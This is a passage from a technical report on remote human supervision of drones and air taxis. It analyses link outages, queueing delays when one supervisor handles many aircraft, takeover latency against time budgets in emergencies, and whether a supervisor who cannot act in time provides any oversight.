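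Sending a command many times can also make a poor link worse. *Reliability of Wi-Fi, LTE, and 5G-Based UAV RC Links in ISM Bands* (2025) cites a test in which frequent control messages over a mobile network overflowed the buffers where data wait for transmission. Video quality and control reliability both got worse.

### How often links fail and for how long

uAvionix gives some of the most detailed figures. In just over 4.3 hours of flight, the C-band radio spent almost 40 minutes without valid messages, the 4G link just over 8 minutes and Starlink 4.5 minutes. The tests used only one C-band ground station and deliberately flew outside its coverage, so they exaggerate how often this kind of radio would fail on a well-planned route. The 4G link had frequent short outages, probably because mobile networks aim their antennas at users on the ground.

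Software that switched to a working link raised the combined availability to 99.98%, a large improvement over any single link. uAvionix counted a gap only once it had lasted 15 seconds, and the combined link exceeded that limit for a total of 3 seconds. Even one such gap in about four hours far exceeds DO-377's limit of one interruption over 3 seconds in 100,000 flight hours.

Switching between ground stations can itself lose messages. Shalkhauser and colleagues had a simulated aircraft switch 599 times in the laboratory. When the equipment did not coordinate its timing closely, each switch lost at least four control messages from the aircraft. With better timing, about half of the switches lost none.

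The terrain matters too, because signals reflected from the surface can cancel the direct signal. Shalkhauser and colleagues calculated how much spare signal strength a C-band link needs for 99.9% availability. At a range of 15 nautical miles (28 km) and a very low angle above the terrain, the link needed about 3.5 times the normal strength over flat land but almost 90 times over open water.

None of these tests measures how often links are lost in everyday service. ICAO expects links that meet its standards to be lost only rarely, but the published flight tests are too short to check this.

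### Failures that break the link and endanger the aircraft

If a link were unavailable 0.02% of the time and its failures were unrelated to other emergencies, the supervisor would be cut off at the start of about 2 in 10,000 emergencies. But if one emergency in 20 also damaged the link, the supervisor would lose contact in about 500 of the 10,000. The one in 20 is invented, but it shows how average availability can understate the risk of losing contact in an emergency.

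An electrical fault can cause both an emergency and a lost link. A short circuit can cut power to the motors and the radio together. Three different radios offer little protection if they all depend on the same power bus. Wiring damage like that in the VX4 crash could also cut the cable to an antenna.

An aircraft that rolls or pitches too far may also block its own signal. When an aircraft is 500 metres up and 20 km from the ground station, the radio path slopes down by only 1.4 degrees. If the aircraft banks towards the station by more than that, its body starts to block the path to an antenna under its belly. A shallow bank may only weaken the signal, because radio waves bend around edges and the antenna sticks out. In an inverted dive like that of the Joby aircraft, an antenna under the belly would point at the sky, and a satellite antenna on top would point at the ground.

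uAvionix's results do not cover such cases. Its pilots were supposed to keep the bank below 20 degrees and climb or descend at no more than 500 feet (150 m) per minute, and the company credits Starlink's high availability partly to these steady flights. A second antenna on the other side of the aircraft would help, provided that it did not share the first one's power supply and cable.

Radio interference can disrupt satellite navigation as well as the link. uAvionix first planned to hold its tests in Alaska, where GPS interference was among the problems it faced. An aircraft that loses both its link and its satellite position may be unable to follow its preprogrammed route, and the supervisor cannot send it a different one.

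## Waiting time when several aircraft need one supervisor

An aircraft in trouble may have to wait because its supervisor is busy with another. This wait is part of takeover latency, and neither a fast link nor quick reactions can remove it. One way to estimate its length is queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines.

### The supervisor as a server

In queueing theory, tasks arrive at a "server", who deals with them one at a time. A task that arrives while the server is busy has to wait. Here the server is the supervisor, and the tasks are alerts, radio calls and anything else that needs the supervisor's full attention. Three quantities describe the system:

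- the arrival rate λ is the average number of tasks that arrive per second;
- the mean service time s is the average number of seconds the supervisor spends on a task;
- the utilization ρ is the fraction of time the supervisor is busy, which equals λ × s.

The simplest model, called M/M/1, has one server. Tasks arrive at random and independently of each other, and service times follow an exponential distribution, in which most tasks are short and a few are very long. The mean wait before the supervisor starts on a task is then

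W = ρ × s / (1 − ρ)

The term 1 − ρ is the fraction of the supervisor's time that is free. As it shrinks, the wait grows ever more steeply. If tasks arrive faster than the supervisor can finish them, the queue never stops growing.

In one NASA simulation, a radio call to an air traffic controller took 14.55 seconds on average when the pilot had four aircraft. With that service time, the model gives these waits:

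| Utilization | Mean wait | Tasks that wait more than a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10 seconds | 3% |
| 70% | 34 seconds | 20% |
| 90% | 131 seconds | 60% |

The mean waiting time includes tasks that do not wait. At 70% utilization, three tasks in ten arrive when the supervisor is free, and the other seven wait almost 50 seconds on average.

### Radio calls for four to twelve air taxis

The call times come from a 2022 experiment in which 12 licensed pilots supervised either four or twelve simulated air taxis between San Jose and San Francisco. The aircraft followed a fixed route, but the pilot had to call a controller several times per flight, for example to request a departure or permission to cross an airport's airspace. Saephan and Sadler, in *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations*, timed 1,075 of these exchanges. They then simulated 1,000 half-hour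 periods for each fleet size from four to twelve aircraft, assuming the pilot handled the calls in the order they came up.

| Aircraft | Utilization | Mean wait | Longest queue (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28% | 5.8 seconds | 1.4 calls |
| 6 | 42% | 10.4 seconds | 2.1 calls |
| 8 | 55% | 17.5 seconds | 2.9 calls |
| 10 | 68% | 29.5 seconds | 3.9 calls |
| 12 | 80% | 56.3 seconds | 5.3 calls |

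Tripling the number of aircraft almost tripled the time the pilot was busy, but the wait for a call to be answered grew nearly tenfold. In one simulated period with twelve aircraft, the pilot handled calls for eleven and a half minutes without a break.

Earlier research found that people supervising several vehicles perform worse when they are busy less than 40% or more than 70% of the time. Pilots supervising six to ten aircraft are within that range, though Saephan and Sadler caution that the range may not apply to this kind of work. Their utilization figures count only time spent on radio calls, so a pilot who is 68% busy with ten aircraft has less than a third of the time left to watch them and deal with anything that goes wrong. In the original experiment, pilots with twelve aircraft rated their workload close to the top of the scale, and even pilots with four often used a wrong call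 sign or frequency.

The model assumes that the pilot moves instantly from one call to the next, which Saephan and Sadler acknowledge is unrealistic. If finding and understanding the next aircraft took 5 seconds, the mean wait with eight aircraft would rise from about 18 to 56 seconds. With twelve aircraft, the work would take more time than the pilot has.

Assuming that call lengths follow an exponential distribution also makes the waits too long. Real radio calls varied much less, with a standard deviation of 5.8 seconds instead of the 14.55 seconds that distribution implies. A standard correction multiplies the mean wait by (1 + c²) / 2, where c is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Here c is 0.4, which reduces the mean wait at 70% utilization from 34 to about 20 seconds. Emergencies probably vary more in length than radio calls, so the correction may be smaller for them.

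### When one cause affects several aircraft

Assuming that calls arrive independently is reasonable for routine calls but not for emergencies, because a thunderstorm, a satellite navigation outage or a fault in software that all the aircraft share can trigger many alerts at once.

Suppose four alerts arrive together and each takes 30 seconds to handle. The supervisor starts on the first immediately, and the others wait 30, 60 and 90 seconds. The supervisor finishes with the last aircraft two minutes after its alert. If twenty alerts arrived together, the last would wait nine and a half minutes.

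The mean wait depends on whether alerts arrive together, which average utilization does not measure. If each of the four aircraft raises one alert an hour that takes 30 seconds to handle, the supervisor spends 3.3% of the time on alerts, and the formula predicts a mean wait of 1 second. If the four alerts always arrive together, utilization is still 3.3%, but the mean wait is 45 seconds.

Saephan and Sadler found a milder form of this effect in their simulations. Among runs with the same number of aircraft, those with the lowest utilization often had longer queues than typical runs, because the calls came in clusters separated by quiet periods.

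Pilots can handle a problem that affects several aircraft at once if they have enough time. In *A Remote, Human-in-the-Loop Evaluation of a Multiple-Drone Delivery Operation*, Sadler, Chandarana and colleagues (2022) closed parts of the airspace without warning, so that pilots had to reroute several delivery drones at once. Automated support made the pilots faster and reduced their perceived workload, but they nearly always avoided the closed areas even without it, so they evidently had enough time to reroute the drones manually. The participants worked from home and told a researcher which commands to enter, so their response times may not match those of pilots at their own controls.

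### Priority rules

Handling urgent alerts first does not change a supervisor's total workload, but it shifts the waiting to aircraft with less urgent alerts. Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011) warn in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control* that failing to attend to high-priority tasks in time can be catastrophic, and argue that computers should help operators direct their attention.

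At 70% utilization, a rare emergency alert that goes ahead of routine calls waits only for the call already in progress. There is a 70% chance of such a call, and under the exponential assumption it has 14.55 seconds left on average, however long it has already lasted. The mean wait is therefore about 10 seconds, compared with 34 without priority. If the supervisor breaks off the call, the wait is shorter still, but they must remember to return to it.

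The order in which a supervisor handles emergencies matters even more when several arrive together. Suppose four drones have time budgets of 130, 100, 70 and 40 seconds, each needs 30 seconds of attention, and equipment delays are negligible. A supervisor who handles them in that order finishes with them after 30, 60, 90 and 120 seconds, which saves the first two but loses the others. Handling them in the reverse order saves all four, because each drone then gets its 30 seconds of attention before its time runs out.

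But "most urgent first" can also fail. If the budgets are 20, 35, 65 and 95 seconds, the supervisor cannot save the first drone. They could save the other three by ignoring it, but if they try to save it first, they will finish with the others after 60, 90 and 120 seconds, too late for all three. To choose correctly, the supervisor needs to know how long each aircraft has and how long each task will take, and working that out also takes time. Software that sorts alerts can help only if its estimates of both are good.

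### Adding a second supervisor

Having two supervisors share a queue reduces waiting by much more than half. If one supervisor is busy 70% of the time with 14.55-second calls, adding a second leaves each busy 35% of the time and cuts the mean wait from 34 seconds to 2. If the pair also took on twice as many aircraft, each would again be busy 70% of the time, but the mean wait would be only 14 seconds, because a call waits only when both are busy. Sharing a queue requires that either supervisor can take over any aircraft without a long briefing.

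A second supervisor helps less when alerts arrive together. If four aircraft send alerts at once and each alert takes 30 seconds to handle, two supervisors can start on two aircraft immediately, but the other two aircraft wait 30 seconds. Eliminating the wait would take four supervisors.

Supervisors can also hand emergencies to a specialist. *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (2022), by ASSURE, a university research alliance funded by the FAA, modelled a person supervising up to 100 delivery drones. The supervisor could hand a drone with a problem to a colleague who dealt only with unexpected events. Handing over a drone added little to the supervisor's workload, and less than keeping it after a lost link or mid-air collision. When an emergency closed part of the airspace, handing over the affected drones reduced the supervisor's workload, because fewer remained to watch.

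The ASSURE simulation is weak evidence that the drones would get help in time, because it simulated the supervisors as well as the drones and modelled workload rather than waiting time. The handover also moves the queue to the specialist, who would receive twenty drones at once if an airspace emergency affected all twenty.

### Fan-out and problems that nobody has noticed

Research on ground robots produced a simpler way to estimate how many vehicles one person can handle. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measured a robot's autonomy by its neglect time. This is how long a person can ignore the robot before its performance falls too low. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, used "fan-out" for the number of robots that one person can operate at once. In its common form,

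fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

where interaction time is how long the person needs to bring the robot back to an acceptable state. If a drone can fly for 5 minutes without attention and then needs 1 minute of it, the fan-out is 6. While the supervisor attends to one drone, the other five fly on by themselves. *FleetScape* (2026), which presents a mixed-reality display for supervising drone fleets, notes that researchers still use the measure.

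The formula assumes perfect timing, with each drone needing help just as the supervisor finishes with the previous one. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore added waiting time:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each drone in the example waits a minute for attention, the fan-out drops from 6 to 3.5. Cummings and Mitchell treat even 3.5 as an upper limit, not as the number of drones one person can safely supervise.

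They also separated two reasons for waiting. An aircraft may wait in a queue while the supervisor works on another one, or it may wait because the supervisor has lost situation awareness and does not realise it needs help. To compare the two, they had 12 people, most with military or pilot training, each supervise four simulated military aircraft in two half-hour sessions, one with 7 events that required a new plan and one with 13. They classed a wait as queueing when the person went straight from one aircraft to another that was waiting, and as lost awareness when an aircraft needed attention but the person was doing nothing.

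Queueing waits averaged 35 seconds, and waits from lost awareness averaged 264 seconds. Lost awareness accounted for 63% of total waiting time, including the time spent solving each problem, in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. Including these waits reduced the estimated fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped. The 36% reduction was with the most automated version, which armed and fired weapons by itself unless the person objected within 30 seconds.

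More software help did not always shorten the waits. One version warned of upcoming busy periods and suggested schedule changes, but its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they neglected the aircraft, and their estimated capacity fell the most.

Only three people used each version, and the simulated mission ran several times faster than real time, so these delays do not transfer directly to civil drones. The distinction between waiting in the queue and waiting to be noticed still applies. The M/M/1 formula assumes that an idle supervisor starts on a new task immediately, so it leaves out the wait to be noticed, which was the longer of the two in this experiment. Adding supervisors or reducing the number of aircraft would shorten the queue, but an aircraft could still wait for minutes if nobody noticed its problem.

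### Experiments with four aircraft and with many more

There is little evidence for the limit of about four aircraft that a consultant took from a NASA presentation. According to Aerospace America, the NASA researchers flew five real drones at once, each with its own supervisor. They then asked operators for feedback on simulations with several aircraft and on still images of a display with ten. The operators said that monitoring ten would greatly reduce their attention to the rest of the control station. The researchers concluded that going from four to ten would change the nature of the task and probably require a new display. These reported findings do not include a measured drop in performance between four aircraft and five.

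Oregon State University's *Drones for disaster response* describes a more direct test, in which certified pilots supervised four large uncrewed aircraft that dropped water or fire retardant on a simulated wildfire. The pilots gave each aircraft simple commands, answered radio instructions from the person coordinating the aircraft over the fire, and watched for other traffic at an airport without a control tower. They managed all four aircraft even in complex situations, but their performance got worse when they had to avoid other traffic, especially when two aircraft entered the area at the same time from distant places. The university's account gives no response times or failure rates, so it doesn't show how much their performance declined.

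Members of the same research group found no such limit with Wing's delivery drones. In the *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, six of the company's pilots each supervised about 30 simulated drones for an hour and about 76 in a second session. Sensor readings such as heart rate and pupil size indicated that their workload stayed in or below the normal range throughout, although the researchers' computer model had predicted overload in both sessions. The researchers concluded that their results "debunk the traditional theory" that more aircraft harm a pilot's performance.

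That conclusion is stronger than the experiment can support. The pilots mainly had to decide whether to pause the system, which stopped any more drones from departing. The experiment excluded their other option, a command to land immediately, so they never had to solve a problem for an individual drone. All six pilots also supervised the larger fleet in their second session, and the researchers attribute the improvement in situation awareness mainly to what the pilots had learned in the first.

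Pilots were slow to notice the weather update, which should have led them to pause deliveries. It was the closest the experiment came to an emergency for the whole fleet. In the first session, four of the six pilots answered incorrectly about the system's status more than two minutes after the update, generally because they had not yet paused the system. Three still answered incorrectly after more than five minutes. The pilots were not overloaded, so their delay resembles the waits caused by lost awareness that Cummings and Mitchell measured. A clear alert might have shortened the delay.

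Larger fleets can still overload a supervisor. *GURU* (2026) cites field studies by Adams and colleagues in which one person supervised 100 robots of different kinds, but the person's workload repeatedly crossed the overload threshold.

### Exceptions and the number of aircraft

These results seem to support the suggestion from NASA's working group that exceptions, meaning events that need a person, drive workload more than the number of aircraft does. The queueing model makes the relationship precise. If N aircraft each raise e exceptions an hour and each exception takes s hours, then

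ρ = N × e × s

Four aircraft that each need help 15 times an hour keep a supervisor as busy as 60 aircraft that each need help once an hour, if the tasks take equally long. A limit on the number of aircraft therefore means little without knowing how often each one needs help and how long each task takes. But doubling the number of aircraft still doubles the supervisor's load, unless each aircraft needs help half as often or each task takes half as long.

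The number of aircraft matters more directly when one cause affects them all. If a navigation outage left 76 drones each needing a separate 30-second decision, the supervisor would take 37.5 minutes to reach the last one, however rare such outages were. If one command could put the whole fleet into a safe state, the supervisor would have only one task. Wing's pilots could stop departures across the fleet with one command, which helps explain why 76 drones were no harder to supervise than 30. The pilots in the wildfire simulation had to command each aircraft separately, and they struggled when two other aircraft arrived at once.

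## When human intervention becomes impossible

Sensors, radio links, queues and the supervisor's thinking all use up some of the time available in an emergency. Adding up these delays shows which emergencies a supervisor can reliably resolve and which will be over before a command from the ground could take effect.

### Adding up the delays

Takeover latency, L, has three parts:

L = E + W + H

- E is the equipment delay, from onboard detection to the alert and from the uplink to the start of the aircraft's response;
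- W is the wait while the supervisor is busy with another aircraft;
- H is the human response, from noticing the alert to entering a command.

If B is the time budget, a supervisor can succeed only when L is less than B.

*A Model of Unmanned Aircraft Pilot Detect and Avoid Maneuver Decisions* (Guendel, Kuffner and Maki, 2017) uses simulator data to break down the human response to traffic alerts in a similar way. The modeled pilot takes an average of 5 seconds to notice an alert and form a plan, 11 seconds to get a controller's approval and 3 seconds to enter the command. The total is 19 seconds, or 8 seconds after a red warning, when the pilot skips the approval.

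The 5-second figure is deliberately cautious. Pilots in Guendel and colleagues' second experiment averaged 3.9 seconds, but the researchers suspected that the pilots were primed to respond quickly because they had come to the experiment to avoid other aircraft. In the first experiment, pilots took longer to begin contacting the controller when the other aircraft was climbing or descending (8.6 seconds) than when it was flying level (4.4 seconds).

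Average delays can be added, but the delays of the slowest pilots can't always be. In this model, one pilot in twenty takes more than 15 seconds to notice and plan, and one in twenty takes more than 9 seconds to enter the command. If the two delays are independent, few pilots are slow at both, and one in twenty takes more than about 19 seconds in total. If the same pilots are slow at both, for example because they are tired, that figure rises to 24 seconds.

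### Three thresholds

As the time budget shrinks, intervention passes three thresholds:

- Unreliable: some supervisors respond in time, but too many do not.
- Humanly impossible: even a prepared expert is too slow.
- Physically impossible: the equipment delay alone exceeds the budget, so a supervisor with no reaction time at all would be too late.

If a small drone tips by 60 degrees within 0.46 seconds of a rotor failure and cannot recover beyond that angle, a remote supervisor could not save it over either a geostationary satellite or direct radio. In the earlier example, the equipment delay over the satellite was 0.85 seconds, which makes intervention physically impossible. Over direct radio the delay was 0.3 seconds, and no person could see the problem and respond in the remaining 0.16 seconds.

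An aircraft in free fall from 100 m has to regain thrust within 2.6 seconds. With direct radio and EASA's minimum pilot reaction time of 1.5 seconds, a prepared expert would have 0.8 seconds to spare if a single command could restore thrust. But NASA's pilots took 4 to 5 seconds just to touch the controls after a red warning, so intervention would be unreliable at best.

The thresholds also depend on which harm the supervisor is trying to prevent. If a sensor first tracks head-on traffic at 1 nautical mile and the closing speed is 270 knots, the aircraft meet after 13 seconds. The drone that Monk and colleagues simulated needs 18 seconds to move 2,200 feet sideways, so it could not achieve that separation even if it began turning immediately. Moving 500 feet (150 m), enough to avoid a near mid-air collision, takes only about 7 seconds. The drone could therefore avoid a collision if the whole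 takeover took no more than about 6 seconds, but a pilot who needs 8 to 10 seconds to send a command would be too late.

### States from which no command can help

Suppose a drone is flying towards a building at 20 metres per second and can only brake, at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 40 metres to stop. If it is closer than that, it will hit the building whatever anyone does.

The drone flies another 6 m during the 0.3-second equipment delay, so a remote command can work only if the drone is at least 46 m away when the emergency begins. If a prepared expert needs 1.5 seconds to take over, the required distance increases by another 30 m. If half of all supervisors need more than 8 seconds, half will fail at 200 m.

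| Distance when the emergency begins | What can stop the drone |
|---|---|
| Less than 40 m | Nothing |
| 40 to 46 m | Only onboard equipment |
| 46 to 76 m | Onboard equipment, or a remote command sent faster than a person can react |
| 76 to 200 m | Onboard equipment, or the faster half of supervisors at most |
| More than 200 m | Onboard equipment, or more than half of supervisors |

Backward reachability applies the same reasoning to any vehicle. It starts from the outcomes to avoid and works backwards to find every state that leads to them. A state includes position, speed, attitude and anything else that affects the vehicle's motion. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) gives the example of two aircraft that must stay five miles apart. The calculation finds all the positions and headings from which they could come too close despite the best possible control.

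Let F be the set of unsafe states, such as those in which the drone touches the building. Let ξ(t; x, u) be the state at time t of an aircraft that starts in state x and receives the sequence of commands u. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023) defines the states that lead to F within a period T as

R(0) = { x : for every u, there is a time t between 0 and T when ξ(t; x, u) is in F }

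To include a delay of τ seconds, the definition has to exclude commands that arrive too early:

R(τ) = { x : for every u that matches the old commands until time τ, there is a time t between 0 and T when ξ(t; x, u) is in F }

A state belongs to R(τ) if the old commands take the aircraft into F before the new one arrives, or if they take it to a state from which even perfect control cannot save it. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) makes the same point about designing automatic controllers. Checking whether the vehicle's present state is safe is not enough, because during the delay it follows commands that nobody can change.

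This gives an exact meaning to "physically impossible": the aircraft's state at the start of the emergency is in R(E), where E is the equipment delay. The time budget is the longest delay τ for which the state is still outside R(τ). For the drone at distance d, with speed v and braking rate a, it is

B = (d − v² / 2a) / v

At 100 m, the time available is 3 seconds. If the link delay varies, a designer who wants a guarantee has to assume the longest possible delay.

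The "old commands" include anything the onboard software does by itself. If the software brakes when it detects the building, the drone at 100 m stops without help and the supervisor has no deadline. Whether a supervisor and link are adequate therefore depends partly on the aircraft's software.

#### An aircraft that might do anything

Whether a collision can still be avoided also depends on what the other aircraft does. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis for Hybrid Systems with Controlled and Forced Transitions* (2023) treats the other aircraft as an opponent that may choose any speed within a known range. The resulting danger zone includes states in which a faster aircraft could get behind the first one and deliberately catch it.

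Worst-case analysis allows for a pilot who chases the drone, which real pilots do not do. Nobody can guarantee safety from a state in this zone, but a collision will not necessarily follow. The analysis is therefore suitable for proving that a supervisor has enough time, but it can exaggerate how often intervention is impossible.

Tabassum and Bai (2021), in *Dynamic Control Allocation between Onboard and Delayed Remote Control*, instead used probabilities to calculate how long a drone could wait for its pilot before its own avoidance system should take over. They considered a drone flying at 55 metres per second, with another aircraft up to 1,500 m away along each horizontal axis. They calculated the waiting time for each combination of positions and speeds, given that the other aircraft might turn, climb or change speed at random.

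The waiting times ranged from 1 to 40 seconds, mostly between 5 and 10, and were shorter for head-on encounters than for overtaking ones. Tabassum and Bai assumed a round-trip link delay of 0.2 to 10 seconds, so a slow link could take up the entire waiting time and leave the pilot no time to act. The waiting times are averages over many possible paths, and some encounters would leave less time.

#### The helicopter calculation

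The helicopter study described earlier instead finds the states from which a safe landing is possible after an engine failure and treats all others as unsafe. For a helicopter at 500 feet (152 m) and 75 knots, *Reachability as a Unifying Framework for Computing Helicopter Safe Operating Conditions* computed a sequence of controls that lands it safely in 9.06 seconds.

That sequence starts when the engine fails, with no allowance for the pilot's reaction delay, which the study left to future work. Any delay would enlarge the unsafe region. If a remote pilot took 9 seconds to send a first command, the computed landing would be almost over.

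The calculation also assumes the best possible control inputs throughout. A pilot who responds immediately but flies the landing less well may fail from a state that the calculation counts as safe.

### Why the average response is not enough

Suppose takeover latency follows a lognormal distribution with a median of 8 seconds and a log-spread of 0.5. The log-spread is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the latency. With these values, about two thirds of responses take between 4.9 and 13.2 seconds, and the mean is 9.1 seconds. The share that misses a budget of B seconds is

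P(L > B) = Φ( ln(8 / B) / 0.5 )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives:

| Time budget | Responses that come too late |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 83% |
| 10 seconds | 33% |
| 20 seconds | 3% |

These illustrative numbers show why comparing averages is misleading. A designer who compared the 9.1-second mean with a 10-second budget would conclude that supervisors have enough time, although a third of them would fail.

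Making responses more consistent helps only if the typical response is already fast enough. If training reduced the log-spread from 0.5 to 0.4, the failure rate would fall from 3% to 1% with 20 seconds available. With 5 seconds available, it would rise from 83% to 88%, because fewer supervisors would be unusually fast.

The time available also varies between emergencies. If the median is still 20 seconds but the times available have the same spread on a log scale as the latencies, and the two are unrelated, the failure rate rises from 3% to about 10%. If 2% of supervisors never notice the alert, at least 2% fail even when several minutes are available.

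Much of the published evidence consists of averages, which hide these failures. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) trained a machine-learning model on 519 mean takeover times from earlier driving experiments. Only one mean was longer than 8.7 seconds, and the researchers excluded it as an outlier. A model trained on means can predict a group's average takeover time, but not how many of its members will take over too late. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites Eriksson and Stanton, who argued that researchers should report full distributions.

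Experienced supervisors do not necessarily intervene sooner. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), experienced operators gave a struggling robot more time to solve its own problem. Novices stepped in when they saw clear signs of trouble, such as the robot stalling, and their timing varied less. Waiting is sensible when a robot is stuck beside a wall, but a supervisor who waits while an aircraft loses altitude uses up the time available to intervene.

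The acceptable rate of supervisor failures depends on how often the emergency occurs and how severe it is. Suppose a malfunction happens once in 100,000 flight hours and is catastrophic unless the supervisor responds in time. To keep catastrophes below one in a billion flight hours, the supervisor may fail only once in 10,000 attempts. With the illustrative distribution, that requires a time budget of 51 seconds. If one failure in 100 were acceptable, 26 seconds would be enough. Nobody has measured remote supervisors often enough to know whether the distribution holds for such rare cases.

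### Emergencies compared

The next table compares time budgets with typical latencies for three supervisors. The attentive supervisor is watching the aircraft with the emergency. The disengaged one has lost track of it. The busy one has also lost track of it and is in the middle of a radio call about another aircraft. Aerospace America reports that operators in NASA's multi-aircraft study could focus on only one issue at a time, so the table assumes that the busy supervisor finishes the call first.

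An asterisk marks an estimate, including calculations from simplified physics.

| Emergency | Time budget | Attentive | Disengaged | Already busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small drone tips after a rotor failure in hover | 0.5 s* | 1.8 s* | 3 s* | 11–18 s* |
| All thrust lost in hover at 30 m | 1.4 s* | 1.8 s* | 3 s* | 11–18 s* |
| VX4 crash, hover at 9 m | 1.6–2.7 s* | 1.8 s* | 3 s* | 11–18 s* |
| All thrust lost in hover at 100 m | 2.6 s* | 1.8 s* | 3 s* | 11–18 s* |
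| Head-on traffic, first tracked at 1 nautical mile | 6 s* | 11–13 s* | 21–23 s* | 29–38 s* |
| All power lost in cruise at 300 m, field 2 km to the side | 17 s* | 8–10 s* | 18–20 s* | 26–35 s* |
| Head-on traffic, first tracked at 3.5 nautical miles | 30 s* | 11–13 s* | 21–23 s* | 29–38 s* |
| Traffic caution 60 seconds before loss of well clear | 45 s* | 19–30 s* | 29–40 s* | 37–55 s* |
| Battery draining, landing site 3 minutes away | 4 min* | 2 min* | 2 min 10 s* | 2 min 20 s* |

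The hover rows deliberately assume favorable conditions, with direct radio and a single button that solves the problem. They assume that an attentive supervisor presses it after 1.5 seconds, EASA's minimum, and a disengaged one after 2.7 seconds, the same time as a driver holding a phone.

In the traffic and cruise rows, the supervisor has to choose a manoeuvre. These rows start from NASA's measured response times and add 10 seconds for a disengaged supervisor to find and understand the aircraft. The traffic rows also include the full 2.5-second equipment allowance. The two head-on rows assume a red warning as soon as the radar has a track, and the caution row includes time to get a clearance. A busy supervisor needs another 8 to 15 seconds to finish a call, depending on how much call lengths vary.

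The time available in the VX4 case depends on how much thrust could have returned. If the rotors had supported the aircraft's full weight again within 1.6 seconds, it would have landed at no more than 10 feet (3 m) per second, the limit of its landing gear. If they had returned with thrust of one and a half times its weight, the time available would have been 2.7 seconds.

The aircraft that loses power in cruise can glide 3 km. As it flies straight on, it loses height and gets farther from the field. After about 17 seconds it could no longer reach the field, even if it lost no height in the turn.

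In that emergency, an attentive supervisor usually has enough time, although the illustrative distribution would still give a failure rate of about 7%. A disengaged supervisor is usually too late, but this result depends heavily on the guess that finding and understanding the aircraft takes 10 seconds. If it took only 5 seconds, a typical disengaged supervisor would just succeed. The busy supervisor would still be too late, and the outcomes in the hover rows would not change.

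The battery row assumes that diagnosis takes two minutes, so a few extra seconds hardly matter. It also assumes that the aircraft raises an alert. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, aircraft whose problems nobody had noticed waited 264 seconds on average, longer than the total time available in this row.

### Whether a supervisor who is too late provides oversight

An operator may name a supervisor as the safeguard against an emergency that lasts two seconds. The argument that such a safeguard is empty has three premises and a conclusion:

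1. A supervisor provides oversight of an emergency only if they can change its outcome.
2. They can change its outcome only if the right command takes effect within the time budget.
3. In some emergencies, even the shortest achievable takeover latency exceeds the time budget.
4. The supervisor therefore provides no oversight of those emergencies.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) supports the first premise. It proposes four conditions for effective oversight of automated systems: the person must have the power to avert the risk, know what to do and when, be able to carry out the action, and want to do so. If a supervisor's command arrives after the crash, the supervisor lacked the power to avert it, even if they were skilled and conscientious.

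The conclusion applies only to preventing the immediate harm. One could reject this premise by defining oversight more broadly, since people can still limit further harm and investigate what happened. After the VX4 crash, for example, the second remote pilot approached the aircraft in protective clothing and shut down its electrical systems, which had developed a high-voltage fault.

The second premise follows from the definition of a time budget if the supervisor has to act after the emergency begins. The third premise needs evidence, and the strongest comes from low hover. A drone that tips over in half a second or an aircraft that loses all thrust at 30 m leaves less time than even a prepared expert needs.

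Damage to the aircraft can be a bigger obstacle than the pilot's reaction time. AAIB (2024) found that damaged wiring prevented the VX4's control system from commanding enough thrust from the remaining motors. A pilot who reacted faster would still have had to send commands through the same damaged system.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes a person's capability to intervene from the feasibility of intervening in a particular situation. Capability includes authority, skill and situation awareness, while feasibility depends partly on the time available. More training or authority therefore cannot make intervention possible when no useful action remains. For emergencies in which intervention is possible but unreliable, the argument supports only the weaker conclusion that the supervisor provides some oversight, but less than their job description suggests.

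#### Acting before the emergency

Supervisors can sometimes prevent an emergency that they could not resolve once it began. They can keep a drone away from a storm, or cancel a flight because a motor has been running hot. The short time available in an emergency does not limit these decisions, because the emergency has not started.

Intervention works only if there is a warning, and the VX4's data contained none. The glue in the broken propeller blade had probably been failing gradually over earlier flights, and later scans of two similar spare blades revealed widespread voids in their glue. A supervisor watching telemetry could not have detected the defect, although a scan on the ground might have found it.

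Software can also call the supervisor earlier. *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (2021) proposes using reachability to decide when a merging automated car needs human control, early enough to avoid a crash comfortably but not so early that it wastes the supervisor's time. But earlier warnings mean more calls. An aircraft can reach an area four times as large in 20 seconds as in 10, so if traffic is spread evenly, doubling the warning time could roughly quadruple the number of possible conflicts within range.

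#### Deciding in advance

A supervisor could also leave standing instructions, such as "if a rotor fails below 50 m, land straight ahead". The onboard software would carry them out immediately, so the supervisor's judgement would affect the outcome without a takeover. Lost-link procedures already work this way.

Standing instructions are a real form of human control, but the person exercises it before the flight, without knowing the details of the emergency. An instruction that is sensible for one fault can do harm when several occur together. In the VX4 crash, the rule that stopped a motor whose tilt position was unknown took away thrust when the aircraft was already falling. Standing instructions therefore give people some influence over such emergencies, but they do not give the supervisor a way to correct a bad instruction in time.

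#### Vetoing the automation

If the automation must wait for consent, the wait reduces the time left to act. With the illustrative latencies, 83% of supervisors would not have responded by the end of a 5-second veto period. A veto works well for slow decisions, such as whether to divert to another airport in ten minutes.

The automation can also act first and let the supervisor reverse the action. *Remote pilot modelling for evaluation of ACAS Xu* (Stroeve, Villanueva-Cañizares and Dean, 2023) describes automatic responses to resolution advisories, and the remote pilot can override these responses. A pilot who disagrees with a turn can stop it partway through but cannot retract an opened parachute, so a later veto provides no oversight of the decision to deploy it.

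#### Commanding the whole fleet

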